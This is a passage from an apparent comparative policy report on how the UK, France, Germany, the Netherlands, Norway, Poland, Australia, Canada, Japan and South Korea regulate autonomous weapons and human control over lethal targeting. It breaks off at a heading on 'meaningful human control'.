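The UK Ministry of Defence published some of that detail in November 2024 in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually known as JSP 936. This internal directive applies to all ministry staff at every stage of a system's life, from early research to disposal. It uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended ones.

JSP 936 does not list forbidden systems. The ministry holds that such a list would be impossible to write because compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does. It accepts that some weapon ideas might be impossible to deliver responsibly, but thinks it "much more likely" that any given idea could be. On that view, no task is ruled out for a machine in advance, including choosing people as targets. Developers have to show that the resulting system is under "meaningful human control", a contested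 standard for how far a person must direct an attack.

The ministry describes an autonomous system as one that can decide on a course of action without depending on human oversight, even if oversight is present. It also requires human involvement that gives meaningful control over every such system's operation and effects. These two statements are compatible only if people can exercise control before the system starts work. JSP 936 supports that reading because it requires teams to define the context in which a system will operate and to constrain its behaviour, for example with limits on place, time or function. If the context changes, someone must reassess how people control the system. A munition cleared for use against ships would need that reassessment before a unit used it on land.

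Who approves a system depends on a rating of its ethical risk:

| Risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Minor or moderate | The service or organisation that owns the project |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Severe or critical | The Second Permanent Secretary, a top civil servant, or exceptionally ministers |

The ministry lists AI in "kinetic effects", meaning physical force, among the uses that merit special attention, but it is not clear what that attention involves. One sentence requires teams to refer such projects to the ministry's AI policy unit "where the level of ethical risk warrants top-level departmental ownership". That condition may apply to all weapons that use AI, or only to the other projects named in the same sentence.

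The rating measures residual risk, the risk that remains if all the safeguards work as intended. A team that is very confident in a drone's geographical limits could therefore rate it as a moderate risk, even if the drone finds and attacks targets by itself, and the service that wants the drone might then make the decision itself. In the United States, good safeguards do not exempt such a weapon from senior review.

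The British rules are broader in other respects. JSP 936 covers semi-autonomous missiles that use AI to recognise a target, and software that suggests courses of action to a commander, neither of which the American senior review covers. But JSP 936 applies only to AI, so a mine, or an old gun that follows fixed rules, counts as "automated" and gets only the ordinary legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires.

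JSP 936 is also less binding than its "musts" suggest. In a covering note, the ministry calls it an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Organisations that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply. A project may "tailor" requirements it cannot meet, after assessing the extra risk. Officials may also trade ethical risks against military effectiveness, as long as the senior officer responsible for AI in their organisation makes sure that someone identifies and manages the results.

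The UK Ministry of Defence promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reported on how far it had implemented its responsible-AI practices, but did not cover the wider effects of military AI.

### Britain since the summer of 2026

Britain's rule on attacks by machines does not appear to have changed under its new prime minister and defence secretary. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer over the summer and, as Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) records, Wes Streeting became the third defence secretary in a few months.

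On 30 November Burnham called on all nations to accept that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), which announced the call, concerns advanced civilian models and the danger that they might improve themselves without human direction, and does not mention weapons. If the principle applied to weapons, it would be much stricter than the 2022 policy.

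Britain's military AI spending and partnerships have grown faster than its rules. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, report that the government's new Defence Investment Plan includes more than $6.6 billion for autonomous systems by 2030. In August Burnham signed an agreement that gives Britain access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military models on battlefield data, and in September he announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. Cole and Wilkinson want mandatory testing and more openness alongside the spending. The Ukrainian data would be a fair test of JSP 936, which requires teams to define where a system will operate and test it for that setting, because a model trained to recognise vehicles on the Ukrainian front may do badly elsewhere.

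In March 2025 Britain ordered Altius loitering munitions for Ukraine. Anduril, their manufacturer, says people operate these drones with less autonomy than the drones are capable of. Britain's 2022 policy would not forbid using them with more autonomy, provided that someone had set suitable limits.

The larger British investment is in the network that finds targets. *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes a plan to spend more than a billion pounds connecting sensors, "deciders" and weapons across the armed forces. The government promised a first version in 2026 and the full web in 2027. Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code* reports that 26 companies have contracts to develop software for the "Decide" part of the British Army's targeting. A person would still choose each target, so the ban on fully autonomous weapons does not apply to these programs,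 and only the general requirements of JSP 936 do. Chris Cole, the director of Drone Wars UK, told Computer Weekly that speeding up these decisions "significantly erodes human oversight".

### France: SALA and SALIA

The French refusal is older. In April 2019 Florence Parly, then minister of the armed forces, said that Terminator would not parade down the Champs-Élysées on 14 July. The chair of the defence committee repeated the line in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 72* (2020). The ministry's ethics committee, the Comité d'éthique de la défense, then set out what the refusal should cover in its *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux* (2021).

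The committee distinguished two kinds of lethal weapon. France renounces the SALA (*système d'armes létal autonome*, a lethal autonomous weapon system), which is programmed so that it can change its own operating rules beyond the limits first set for it and use that freedom to decide on an action without the command having assessed the situation. France allows the SALIA (*système d'armes létal intégrant de l'autonomie*), which has some autonomy but stays within those limits.

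Under the committee's definition of a SALIA, a commander who has assessed the situation may hand over "critical functions" (identification, classification, interception and engagement) to the machine for a limited time, in a limited space and under conditions. The French distinction between permitted and prohibited weapons therefore does not depend on whether a person approves each attack.

A commander might send a drone to destroy armoured vehicles in one valley over the next twenty minutes. The drone may choose and strike a vehicle without further human approval and still be a SALIA. If it finds nothing, and its programming lets it move on to the next valley or add lorries to its target list without approval, it is a SALA. In English, even the SALIA would be called an autonomous weapon, so the French terms are easy to mistranslate.

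The committee requires technical or organisational guarantees so that the distinction does not depend on a commander's good behaviour. These must prevent a SALIA from failing, being diverted to another use, or depriving the command of its two essential tasks, assessing the situation and reporting on what happened. A SALIA may never operate without a mission frame, which sets the objective, limits of space and time, constraints and rules of engagement. It may give another SALIA a task outside that frame only if the chain of command approves. The committee did not forbid a weapon to learn during a mission, but recommended that the forces define the conditions under which that is allowed. This leaves open the difficult case of a weapon that may change how it recognises a target while it is in the air.

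The committee rejected SALA outright, arguing that such weapons would break the chain of command, could not be guaranteed to comply with the law of war and would conflict with the ethics of French soldiers. Its most distinctive argument is constitutional. French law recognises a principle that the state must be free to dispose of its armed force, and the committee holds that a weapon able to rewrite its own limits would violate that principle. If a French court agreed, the ban would have a stronger legal basis than any other in Europe. But the committee's opinion is only advisory, and its interpretation of the constitution is not binding.

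The government's declared policy binds French forces. When the opinion came out, the ministry promised to study it and condemned any wish to "develop, use or export" fully autonomous weapons, ActuIA reported. It described these weapons, in nearly the committee's terms, as systems able to change their rules for using lethal force beyond the limits originally set.

In May 2023, members of the National Assembly tried to add firmer provisions to the military programming law for 2024 to 2030. *Amendement n° DN549* (Chatelain and Bayou, 2023) would have required constant human oversight of new drones, but its sponsors withdrew it. *Amendement n° DN411* (Roussel, Bourouaha and colleagues) called for a parliamentary debate and a French push for an international ban on lethal autonomous weapon systems (SALA), but nobody moved it.

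Chatelain and Bayou used "SALA" for any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention. A more recent report from a Paris business school, EGE's *Cadre juridique éthique et normatif*, uses it for weapons that do so without *sufficient* human intervention. Many weapons that the ethics committee would call SALIA, and allow, fit the first definition, and some may fit the second. An ally who hears that France has renounced SALA needs to ask which definition the speaker means.

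The committee returned to military AI in *Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées*, written after the ministry set up its own AI agency in May 2024. It is more relaxed about degrees of autonomy there than in its earlier work. It says the role of human decisions should depend on context, including how hostile the environment is, and remain subject to the commander's assessment of the situation. The committee recommends that systems let commanders adjust how automated some functions are. This suits a force that expects jamming, and it means the same French drone might need human approval to strike on one day and not on the next, without crossing the line between SALIA and SALA.

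French purchases of loitering munitions have not yet tested that line. France has bought the American Switchblade 300, which falls well inside the limits because its operator picks the target on a video feed and can call off the attack. FMES, a strategic studies institute in Toulon, argued that the debate had focused too narrowly on SALA and should also cover other systems and the respective roles of people and technology in the chain of decision (FMES, 2025).

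### Germany's coalition agreements

German governments have stated their position in coalition agreements, which parties sign before they govern together. In 2013 the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats promised to work for a ban on fully automated weapons that take the decision to use force away from people. In 2018 the same parties rejected autonomous weapons that are "removed from human control". In 2021 the Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats rejected lethal autonomous weapons that are "completely" removed from human control, and promised to push for an international ban on them.

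The word added in 2021 made the refusal cover fewer weapons. The 2018 sentence might have covered a drone that someone launches into a chosen area and cannot recall, because it is partly out of human control after launch. Under the 2021 sentence, the drone's makers could argue that the refusal doesn't apply because a person chose the place, the time and the kind of target.

The 2025 agreement between the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats does not appear to repeat the rejection, and it treats AI and armed drones as technologies that the armed forces need. The omission is weak evidence of a change of policy, because a new agreement does not have to restate everything the parties still believe. But coalition agreements are not law. They bind the parties politically, and only while the coalition lasts, so the 2021 promise ended with the government that made it. The rejection is now based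 on what German officials have told parliament over the years and on the position that German diplomats have taken at the United Nations. It is uncertain how firmly the present coalition holds to it.

In early 2026 Germany agreed to buy loitering munitions from two German start-ups, Helsing and Stark. Helsing advertises that its HX-2 drone can find its target again by itself when the enemy jams its signals, while an operator stays "in or on the loop". That description allows for a weapon that attacks without specific approval, because an operator "on the loop" only has to be able to halt an attack. Even such a weapon would not breach Germany's 2021 wording, since a person who can halt an attack has not lost control completely.

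### The Netherlands, Norway and the eastern allies

The Dutch government took its definition of an autonomous weapon from a 2015 report by two of its advisory councils. Such a weapon selects and attacks targets matching predefined criteria after a human has decided to deploy it, and no human can stop it once the attack has begun. Unusually, the government accepted that such a weapon could be under meaningful human control. In the Dutch view, people exercise that control in the "wider loop", the planning in which they choose the objective, the weapon and the area, and weigh the likely harm to civilians. The Dutch reject weapons that fall outside this loop. Their position is close to the British idea of control through parameters, but the Dutch openly call weapons they would allow "autonomous".

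Norway has taken its position mainly through diplomacy. In 2022 it joined Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden in a paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. The paper proposed a two-tier approach. States would outlaw lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. They would regulate all other weapons with autonomous functions, for example by limiting their targets and where and how long they operate. The paper shows how close these governments' positions are, but it is a negotiating proposal and does not set rules for their armed forces.

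The Naval Strike Missile, built by the Norwegian company Kongsberg and used by several allies, is an example of what the second tier has to cover. Its infrared seeker can recognise particular ships and tell them from others nearby. If the crew has selected the ship, the missile is semi-autonomous in American terms. Norwegian policy would permit it whether or not the crew had done so, since people choose the area and the type of ship before launch.

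Neither Poland nor Estonia appears to have published a national rule on what a machine may attack. Poland has been more cautious than Norway about new prohibitions. In 2023 it joined the United States, Britain and others in proposing draft articles that would ban autonomous weapons only if they cannot be used in accordance with the law of war, however autonomous they are. In 2025 Poland's armaments agency signed a framework agreement for close to 10,000 Warmate loitering munitions, made by the Polish company WB Group. No published Polish rule would stop a later software update from letting these munitions choose their own targets, although Poland, as a party to Additional Protocol I, would have to review the modified weapon.

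### How much a ban on "full" autonomy forbids

Critics object that these governments have given up a weapon they neither had nor wanted. The French and British texts both partly support this objection. A French parliamentary inquiry into SALA, published by the Assemblée nationale, concluded in 2020 that fully autonomous lethal weapons are of no operational interest to the forces. It also predicted that more autonomous weapons would "without question" appear in the near future. These would be SALIA, which the ban does not cover.

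Britain says it has no fully autonomous weapons, though it operates Phalanx, a shipboard gun that detects incoming missiles and fires on them automatically. That statement is consistent with operating Phalanx because a crew decides when to switch the gun to automatic and can switch it off. But "fully autonomous", used this way, excludes the best-known weapon that selects and engages targets by itself. POST, the British Parliament's science research office, cites an estimate that 89 countries use automatic air defences of some kind. Drone Wars UK calls the British rule on human involvement "vague to the point of meaninglessness".

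Probably none of the European refusals would have covered the ten drones that Ukraine reportedly launched in 2024, which nobody could watch or recall. A British officer could argue that choosing the area and the flight time amounted to setting parameters. The French definition of SALA includes only weapons that can change their own limits, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that these drones could. People chose where and when to send them, so they were not "completely" outside human control in the German sense. The conditions France sets for SALIA, which it permits, might still have prevented their use. The French committee requires technical validation before use and systematic feedback afterwards, and the Ukrainian test seems to have produced little data.

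The British government has answered the objection most directly, in its reply to a House of Lords committee on AI in weapons. Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI* quotes its view that basing a treaty ban on a definition of autonomous weapons would threaten British defence interests "at the worst possible time", given the war in Ukraine. The government also argued that adversaries have made no similar promises. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence warned that states would find it hard to agree on definitions, and that any international approach must not become redundant or easy to circumvent as technology develops. *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* points instead to the government's principles and to the policies and controls it is developing with outside experts.

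This is a reasonable argument against a badly drafted treaty, but it does not explain why the ministry could not define "fully autonomous" in its own policy, which it can rewrite whenever technology changes. Without a definition, an ally cannot tell from the public text which weapons Britain has promised not to build.

The French reply is better because it gives engineers something to check. The ethics committee insists that SALA and SALIA differ in nature, not merely in degree, and its definition turns on whether a weapon can alter its own rules of use. The committee also thought it "not improbable" that a hostile state or terrorist group would use SALA, so it wanted French research to continue to help the forces defend against them. More weapons may fit the category now than in 2021. A swarm whose members reassign tasks among themselves, or a drone that updates its target model in flight,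 could cross the French line by accident, so engineers may have to design around the ban even if no general ever wanted a SALA.

Supporters of the two-tier approach can argue that critics focus on the wrong tier, because the outright ban is a backstop and the regulations on all other autonomous weapons are meant to provide most of the control. That is a fair answer as long as this second tier exists. In Britain it consists largely of internal risk ratings that outsiders do not see, and in France of committee recommendations that the ministry may disregard. Germany, the Netherlands and Norway have proposed an international second tier but have published less about the one they apply at home.

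### The positions compared

| Country | Main text | Legal force | Ruled out | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2022 policy statement and JSP 936 | Government policy; JSP 936 binds ministry staff but permits tailoring | Weapons that identify, select and attack without suitable human involvement | Any weapon under meaningful human control, including control through limits set before launch |
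| France | Ministers' declarations; 2021 opinion of the Comité d'éthique de la défense | Government policy; the opinion is advisory | SALA, which can change their own rules beyond the set frame | SALIA, which may select and attack within a commander's frame |
| Germany | 2021 coalition agreement; the 2025 agreement appears to be silent | Political promise by a former coalition; diplomatic position | Lethal weapons completely outside human control | Weapons over which people keep some control |
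| Netherlands | Government's response to its advisory councils; 2022 joint paper | Government policy and diplomatic position | Weapons beyond meaningful human control | Autonomous weapons that people control through the "wider loop" of planning |
| Norway | 2022 joint paper | Diplomatic position | Lethal weapons completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command | Other autonomous functions, with limits on target, time and area |
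| Poland | 2023 joint draft articles; no national rule apparent | Diplomatic position | Weapons that cannot be used lawfully | Any autonomous weapon that can be used lawfully |
| Estonia | No national rule apparent | None beyond the law of war | Whatever the law of war forbids | Whatever the law of war permits |

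## What Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea allow and rule out

Of these four allies, only Canada has published a rule that a human must stay "in the loop" whenever its forces use AI for lethal force. Australia relies on many smaller controls throughout a weapon's life, and Japan on checks during development. South Korea does not appear to have published a rule of its own.

Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea are all parties to Additional Protocol I, so each must carry out weapons reviews. All four have endorsed the 2023 Political Declaration on military AI, a non-binding American initiative. Its members promise that senior officials will oversee AI weapons and that there will be safeguards, such as a way to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration does not require a person to approve each attack. At the UN, the four co-sponsored draft articles in 2023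 with the United States, Britain and Poland.

### Australia's system of control

In a 2019 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, Australia described its approach as a "system of control" that "incrementally builds upon itself, embedding controls into military processes and capability" (quoted in Digital Watch's session report, *UN GGE on LAWS*, 2019). On this view, people control a weapon through many decisions, most of them made long before anyone fires it.

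Sanders (2024), in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, explains the idea using a rifle. Before a soldier pulls the trigger, a government has decided to buy the rifle, testers have confirmed it performs as expected, instructors have taught the soldier its limits, and commanders have restricted when the soldier may shoot. The 2019 paper applies the same reasoning to autonomous weapons in nine stages. These start with the government's strategic priorities and include testing, legal review, and the rules of engagement and targeting directives for a deployment. After an operation, lessons from an evaluation inform all the other stages.

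This approach allows considerable autonomy. Sanders, a former Australian Army legal officer, concludes that with suitable design and deployment controls, a fully autonomous weapon could lawfully carry out lethal strikes with no human intervention after the decision to deploy it. An early control can replace a later one. For instance, proportionality depends on the military value of a strike at a particular time and place, which software may be unable to assess. The people who program or deploy the weapon can block it from striking in circumstances where it cannot make that assessment.

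The harder task is to decide how good each control must be. Testers can count how often a bullet hits a target at a given range, but for an autonomous weapon someone must also decide how reliably it has to recognise its targets and whether it can abort when something else enters the blast area. In 2024 Sanders argued that Australia still had to set these standards and decide which legal judgments depend too much on context to leave to a machine. Sanders also saw a risk that officials could claim to follow the system without doing anything new, because it largely describes how modern armed forces already buy and use weapons. And when control is divided among many people, each may assume that someone else is responsible for complying with the law.

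The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (March 2026) partly addresses that last problem. An identifiable "Accountable Officer" must answer for an AI system at each stage of its life. Before handing the system on, that officer must document its risks, limitations and controls and tell the next officer about them. The officer remains accountable even after delegating authority.

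The department lists capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities as examples of Accountable Officers. These people mostly buy, manage or design equipment. Everyone else remains accountable for their own contribution. The department does not specify whether a commander who launches a drone becomes the drone's Accountable Officer, so the policy is clearer about who is accountable for the drone than for a particular strike.

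The Accountable Officer must also ensure that a system has a suitable "control model" for how people and the AI interact. Examples range from direct human oversight, in or on the loop, to "Machine-Machine-Teaming". The department does not make any model compulsory for lethal force. One of its five principles, "human-centric", only requires staff to consider how AI will affect people and does not require human control.

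Australia's policy does not ban any class of weapon, so the law sets the outer limit. *Australia's Submission to the UN Secretary-General's Report* (2025) commits the government to not deploying anything that cannot be used in accordance with Australia's international obligations.

The Australian Parliament's report *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues* records a subcommittee's understanding that autonomous weapons "generally" need a human in or on the loop to decide to inflict harm. Its source for this is RAND Australia, a research organisation, not a Defence rule. The Australian Human Rights Commission wanted to prohibit lethal technology that cannot work with an informed human in the loop. It also objected that no mechanism forces states to review their weapons and that they need not publish the reviews. The subcommittee nevertheless concluded that existing law,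 including the duty to review weapons, was adequate.

The Department of Defence told the subcommittee that it reviews "new and materially modified weapons". Someone has to decide whether a retrained model counts as "materially modified", as with the American word "substantially".

Australian terms can also mislead allies. According to RAND's evidence, the Australian Army divides systems into "remote operated", "automatic", "autonomic" and "autonomous". An "automatic" system keeps a human in the loop, whereas in Britain an "automated" weapon may fire without anyone's approval. An Australian and a British officer could therefore agree to use an "automatic" gun but expect it to behave differently.

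A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, argues that published Australian doctrine still sets no standard for how a commander should decide on a strike recommended by AI. It describes an officer who has ninety seconds to approve a target and must invent a procedure on the spot. The article calls on Defence to publish a matrix that sets a standard for each combination of targeting phase, time available and AI role. This is one author's view, and classified orders may contain more, but the text of the March policy supports the complaint. The example is also an easy case for the rules because a person still approves the target, which may not happen with a weapon that finds its target after launch.

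### Canada's human in the loop

Canada's *Department of National Defence and Canadian Armed Forces Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) sets the level of human involvement according to risk. Its *Guiding Principles* allow minimal involvement in low-risk uses, but "applications involving lethal force must always retain the human in the loop".

If "in the loop" has its usual American meaning, this is stricter than any of the American or European rules. It would limit Canada to semi-autonomous weapons and rule out even operator-supervised autonomous weapons.

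The principle does not define "the loop". American officials have used the phrase loosely, and a Canadian official might likewise count an operator who only supervises as being in the loop. The scope of "applications involving lethal force" is also unclear. It could include software that recommends targets. It makes no exception for defence, so it could also include the Phalanx gun on Canada's frigates, which can fire automatically. But the gun may fall outside the strategy, because the department notes that many older technologies once called AI are no longer considered AI.

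The strategy guides the defence department and the armed forces but is not a statute. The department promised to follow it with an implementation directive setting out responsibilities and timelines, which would be the natural place to specify who must be in the loop and what that person must approve. Without those details, commanders could apply the principle differently. According to the strategy, each command had been dealing with AI separately.

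In the same document's foreword, the deputy minister and the chief of the defence staff warn that Canada will lose credibility unless it can sense, decide and act with its allies "at a pace enabled by AI". That is a reason to loosen the rule, because a person who has to approve every target will sometimes be the slowest part of that process.

Canada's diplomacy has not been consistent either. In 2019 the prime minister, Justin Trudeau, told the foreign minister to advance international efforts to ban fully autonomous weapons. The draft articles that Canada co-sponsored four years later would ban only those that cannot be used lawfully. CKOM reported that the defence minister, Bill Blair, told a 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul that AI should improve the work of military personnel but not replace it. His statement fits the strategy but adds no detail to it.

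### Japan's checks during development

Japan's defence minister, Gen Nakatani, announced the country's rules on 6 June 2025. He linked the wider use of AI to new ways of fighting and a rapidly shrinking population, according to the ministry's transcript, *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani on Friday, June 6, 2025* (2025). The Ministry of Defense's *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (2025) contains the rules. They apply to equipment that uses machine learning, mainly prototypes, from the first concept to the end of development.

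Officials first sort a project by what its AI can affect. If the AI's output has no effect on any function with "destructive capability", the project is low-risk, and the office running it largely checks its own work. A self-driving supply truck would be low-risk, but a boat whose software picks the vessel to fire on would not. Software that only recommends targets to a separate missile battery is harder to classify, because its category depends on whether officials treat the software and the battery as one system.

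Every other project goes to a legal and policy review before it starts. The project office has to defend its concept at a ministry meeting that includes legal experts. The reviewers apply two tests, together called Requirement A:

- **A-1, the law:** the concept must allow the weapon to distinguish military targets, avoid excessive civilian harm, take precautions and otherwise comply with international and Japanese law.
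- **A-2, human involvement:** the project must not be an autonomous weapon with lethal force that operates "completely without human involvement".

If a project fails, the ministry cancels it. If it passes, the ministry classes it as high-risk and sends it to a technical review.

Ministry staff who know AI carry out the technical review, consulting outside experts when needed. The reviewers meet at milestones, such as before the project begins, design approval, testing and operation. Their seven requirements include a design that lets the operator intervene and exercise control at an appropriate time and to an appropriate degree, measures against excessive trust in the machine, tests on data that resemble real operations, and a safety mechanism. To help project offices check these points, the ministry refers them to an American toolkit, which includes a nine-question test of how much people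 trust a system.

Japan's test is broader than the American senior review in one way. A missile that uses machine learning to home in on a ship an officer has chosen would go through both Japanese reviews, because its AI affects a destructive function. The United States would exempt the same missile from senior review as semi-autonomous.

The word "completely" makes the ban in A-2 narrower than it first appears, leaving developers the same loophole as in Germany's 2021 coalition agreement. A more useful question on the reviewers' checklist is whether the concept allows "an appropriate level of human judgment" within a responsible chain of command. This closely resembles the American standard, and the ministry does not define "appropriate" either.

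A-2 also applies only to lethal force. In the 2019 UN talks, Japan said that fully autonomous lethal weapons do not allow meaningful human control, but it wanted more discussion of what "lethality" means. A weapon that targeted only uncrewed vehicles might therefore pass A-2 with no human involvement. It would still count as high-risk and need the technical review.

The ministry describes A-2 as its current policy stance and may revise it as international discussions develop. It also intends to apply the guideline flexibly and to handle projects already under way in June 2025 case by case. Ministry officials screen the ministry's own projects, which The Japan Times points to as a more basic weakness. The reviews also depend on how much private companies disclose about their AI.

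The guideline does not cover weapons that Japan buys ready-made from abroad, because Japan does not develop them. They still need a weapons review, but the review need not apply A-2. The ministry recommends that, after development and thorough trials, responsibility for managing an AI system's risks pass to the units that use it. The guideline gives those units no rules on when the weapon may attack.

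Pressure on those units to move quickly is growing. In September 2026, a Japanese defense ministry official warned that working with American forces would be difficult if Japanese forces could not keep up, according to Adnkronos' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (2026). The ministry called for "maximum use of AI" while keeping people involved, but the article does not specify what those people would have to do.

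### South Korea and the sentry guns

South Korea's defence ministry does not appear to have published a rule on when a machine may attack, although it has said a good deal about military AI. It co-hosted the 2024 Seoul summit, and its press release, *The military application of AI is a double-edged sword... requiring global cooperation* (2024), reported progress in discussions on responsible use. South Korea later sent the UN its views on military AI in areas other than lethal autonomous weapons.

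South Korea has been preparing more detailed documents. *South Korea to move decisively in adopting AI in defense operations* (Yoo, 2025) cited a ministry official's plan for a comprehensive defence AI policy paper by early 2026, but it is unclear whether the ministry has published it. The technology and quality arm of the arms procurement agency has also set up a working group on standards for AI weapons, according to MLex's *South Korea working on standards for AI-applied weapons development*. Digital Watch's *Defence AI Centre at heart of Korean strategy* reports that the group has about 30 experts and covers safety and reliability. Such standards can establish how well a weapon must work, but even a very reliable weapon still needs a rule on when it may fire.

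The question matters especially on South Korea's border with North Korea. *South Korean Military-AI Integration* (Choi, 2026) says the country's shrinking population, one of the pressures on its armed forces, makes it necessary to replace human sentries with autonomous systems.

In 2010 South Korea tried out the SGR-A1, an armed sentry robot made by Samsung Techwin with a machine gun, cameras and heat sensors. Press accounts have often said it had an automatic mode in which it could open fire by itself. But unnamed officials who described the trial to reporters said the robot alerted a command post, where an operator could order it to shoot. A company spokesman told the American military newspaper Stars and Stripes that the robots could watch automatically but could not automatically fire at what they detected.

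A second gun, the Super aEgis II, shows why such accounts can conflict. Engineers at its South Korean maker, DoDAAM, told the BBC in 2015 that the original version could fire by itself. Customers had asked for safeguards, so the company added a step that requires a human operator to give permission. The gun could evidently find and shoot a person without help, and the company could presumably remove the permission step.

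The better evidence therefore suggests that a person had to order these guns to fire. If that is still true, they are not autonomous weapons. But the evidence comes from manufacturers and unnamed officials, most of it is more than ten years old, and none of it is a published rule. It doesn't rule out a different setting today or different orders in a war.

*‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나*, an October 2026 article in the magazine Hankyoreh 21, includes South Korea among the countries developing weapons with less human involvement. Its example is an army exercise that combined soldiers with AI, robots and uncrewed vehicles. The exercise shows that the army is using more machines, but not that any of them may fire without approval.

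A sentry gun that chose its own targets would raise harder legal questions than a ship's anti-missile gun because its targets are people. Few civilians enter the border zone, which makes it easier to tell combatants from civilians, but North Korean soldiers have crossed it to defect. A gun that fired at any human shape moving south could kill someone trying to surrender. The American directive would require senior review of such a gun even if an operator were watching.

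### The positions compared

| Country | Main public text | Ruled out | Still undecided at the moment of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 2019 UN paper; March 2026 AI policy | Weapons that cannot be used lawfully | Whether anyone must approve or watch the attack |
| Canada | 2024 AI strategy | AI applications involving lethal force without a human in the loop | What the person in the loop must do |
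| Japan | June 2025 guideline on research and development | Development of lethal autonomous weapons that operate completely without human involvement | How units may use a weapon that has passed the reviews |
| South Korea | No national rule apparent; 2023 joint draft articles | Weapons that cannot be used lawfully | Whether a machine may fire without approval |

*I, Killer Robot*, an Australian commentary in The Strategist, groups all four countries with Britain and the United States as accepting lethal autonomous weapons if there is "meaningful human intervention". This fairly summarizes their shared diplomacy but leaves out how Canada's published rule differs from Australia's.

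### One drone under each set of rules

Suppose a navy wants a drone that can search a strait for enemy landing craft for forty minutes without a radio link and attack any it finds.

In Australia, testers would measure how well the weapon distinguishes landing craft from ferries, lawyers would review it, and an Accountable Officer would record its limits. Rules of engagement might then confine it to a certain stretch of water, or allow its use only after civilian traffic had stopped. In Japan, reviewers would consider the concept before development began and decide whether choosing the strait, the time and the type of vessel involves enough human judgment. If they decided it did, technical reviewers would follow the design until it was ready for operation.

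Suppose that, twenty minutes after launch, a ferry full of evacuees comes alongside a landing craft and nobody can call the drone back. Under the Australian system, the outcome depends on whether an earlier control covers this case, perhaps by making the drone abort when it detects another vessel nearby. The Japanese reviewers should have asked whether the concept included measures to prevent excessive civilian harm, so they might have insisted on the same feature. Neither government has published how often the drone must abort correctly, or the largest area or longest flight its forces may allow.

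Canada's rule, read strictly, would bar the drone from attacking a landing craft until a person had selected it. Without a link, nobody could select one that the drone found after launch. That protects the ferry, but an enemy who jams the radio can also protect every landing craft that nobody had selected before launch. South Korea appears to have no public rule that would decide the case, so its commanders would have to rely on the law of war and on orders that outsiders cannot see.

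## When a human must be asked, and what the human must decide

On a strict reading, Canada's rule requires commanders to have a person select the target before the weapon fires. Most other allies start from a general standard of human involvement and leave commanders to work out who must approve what. The United States calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Britain for "context-appropriate human involvement". Campaigners and several European governments prefer "meaningful human control".

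A person could approve each target as the weapon finds it, a kind of target within a set area and period, or only the launch. None of the three phrases mentions any of these options, so readers have to infer what each phrase requires from the surrounding texts and officials' statements about them.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Department of Defense requires that a weapon's design allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate judgment, so a well-designed weapon meets this standard even if a particular commander uses it thoughtlessly. Other paragraphs of Directive 3000.09 require anyone who authorises, directs or carries out the use of the weapon to do so with "appropriate care" and within the law of war and the rules of engagement. They also require the services to certify that operators have had the right training.

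American officials explained the word "appropriate" in an August 2018 white paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes. They called it "a flexible term" and said that no single level of judgment suits every context. The right level can differ across weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

In practice, the standard requires a person to pick the target only when the weapon is semi-autonomous, and one choice may cover a whole formation. For an autonomous weapon, a person must decide to activate it, but a bare order to launch would not be enough. The weapon must finish its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, so the commander must already have some limits in mind.

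The directive does not give the rank of the person who decides. Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College, complains that the directive sets out how officials approve a weapon's development but gives commanders almost no guidance before they use one. Deveraux counts nearly two dozen uses of "appropriate" in the short text and points out that its duty of care would fit any weapon.

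### "Context-appropriate human involvement"

In June 2022, the UK Ministry of Defence introduced the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement" for weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The phrase is as flexible as the American one, and officials have explained it less. In a 2024 submission to the UN, the UK Government defined fully autonomous weapons as those that operate without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility, and said it had none. The submission confirms what the 2022 policy implied, but its definition depends on the same unexplained phrase.

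UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* includes the ministry's scale of autonomy. "Highly autonomous" systems, at the top, make their own decisions within goals that people have set. One level down, an operator selects an action and the system carries it out under supervision, in specified conditions. Officials could have used the scale to state how much autonomy a weapon may have against which targets, but the phrase "context-appropriate" does not assign any weapon to a level.

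Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022) records a House of Lords question about how the ministry would elaborate on the phrase to give officers guidance on which weapons, practices and uses were acceptable. JSP 936, the ministry's 2024 directive on AI, partly addresses this by requiring project teams to define a system's context and limit its behaviour. But an officer using a loitering munition still could not learn from the directive whether someone must approve the next target. The ministry accepts control through limits set beforehand, so approving a class of targets in a set area can be enough.

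### "Meaningful human control" and the American objection

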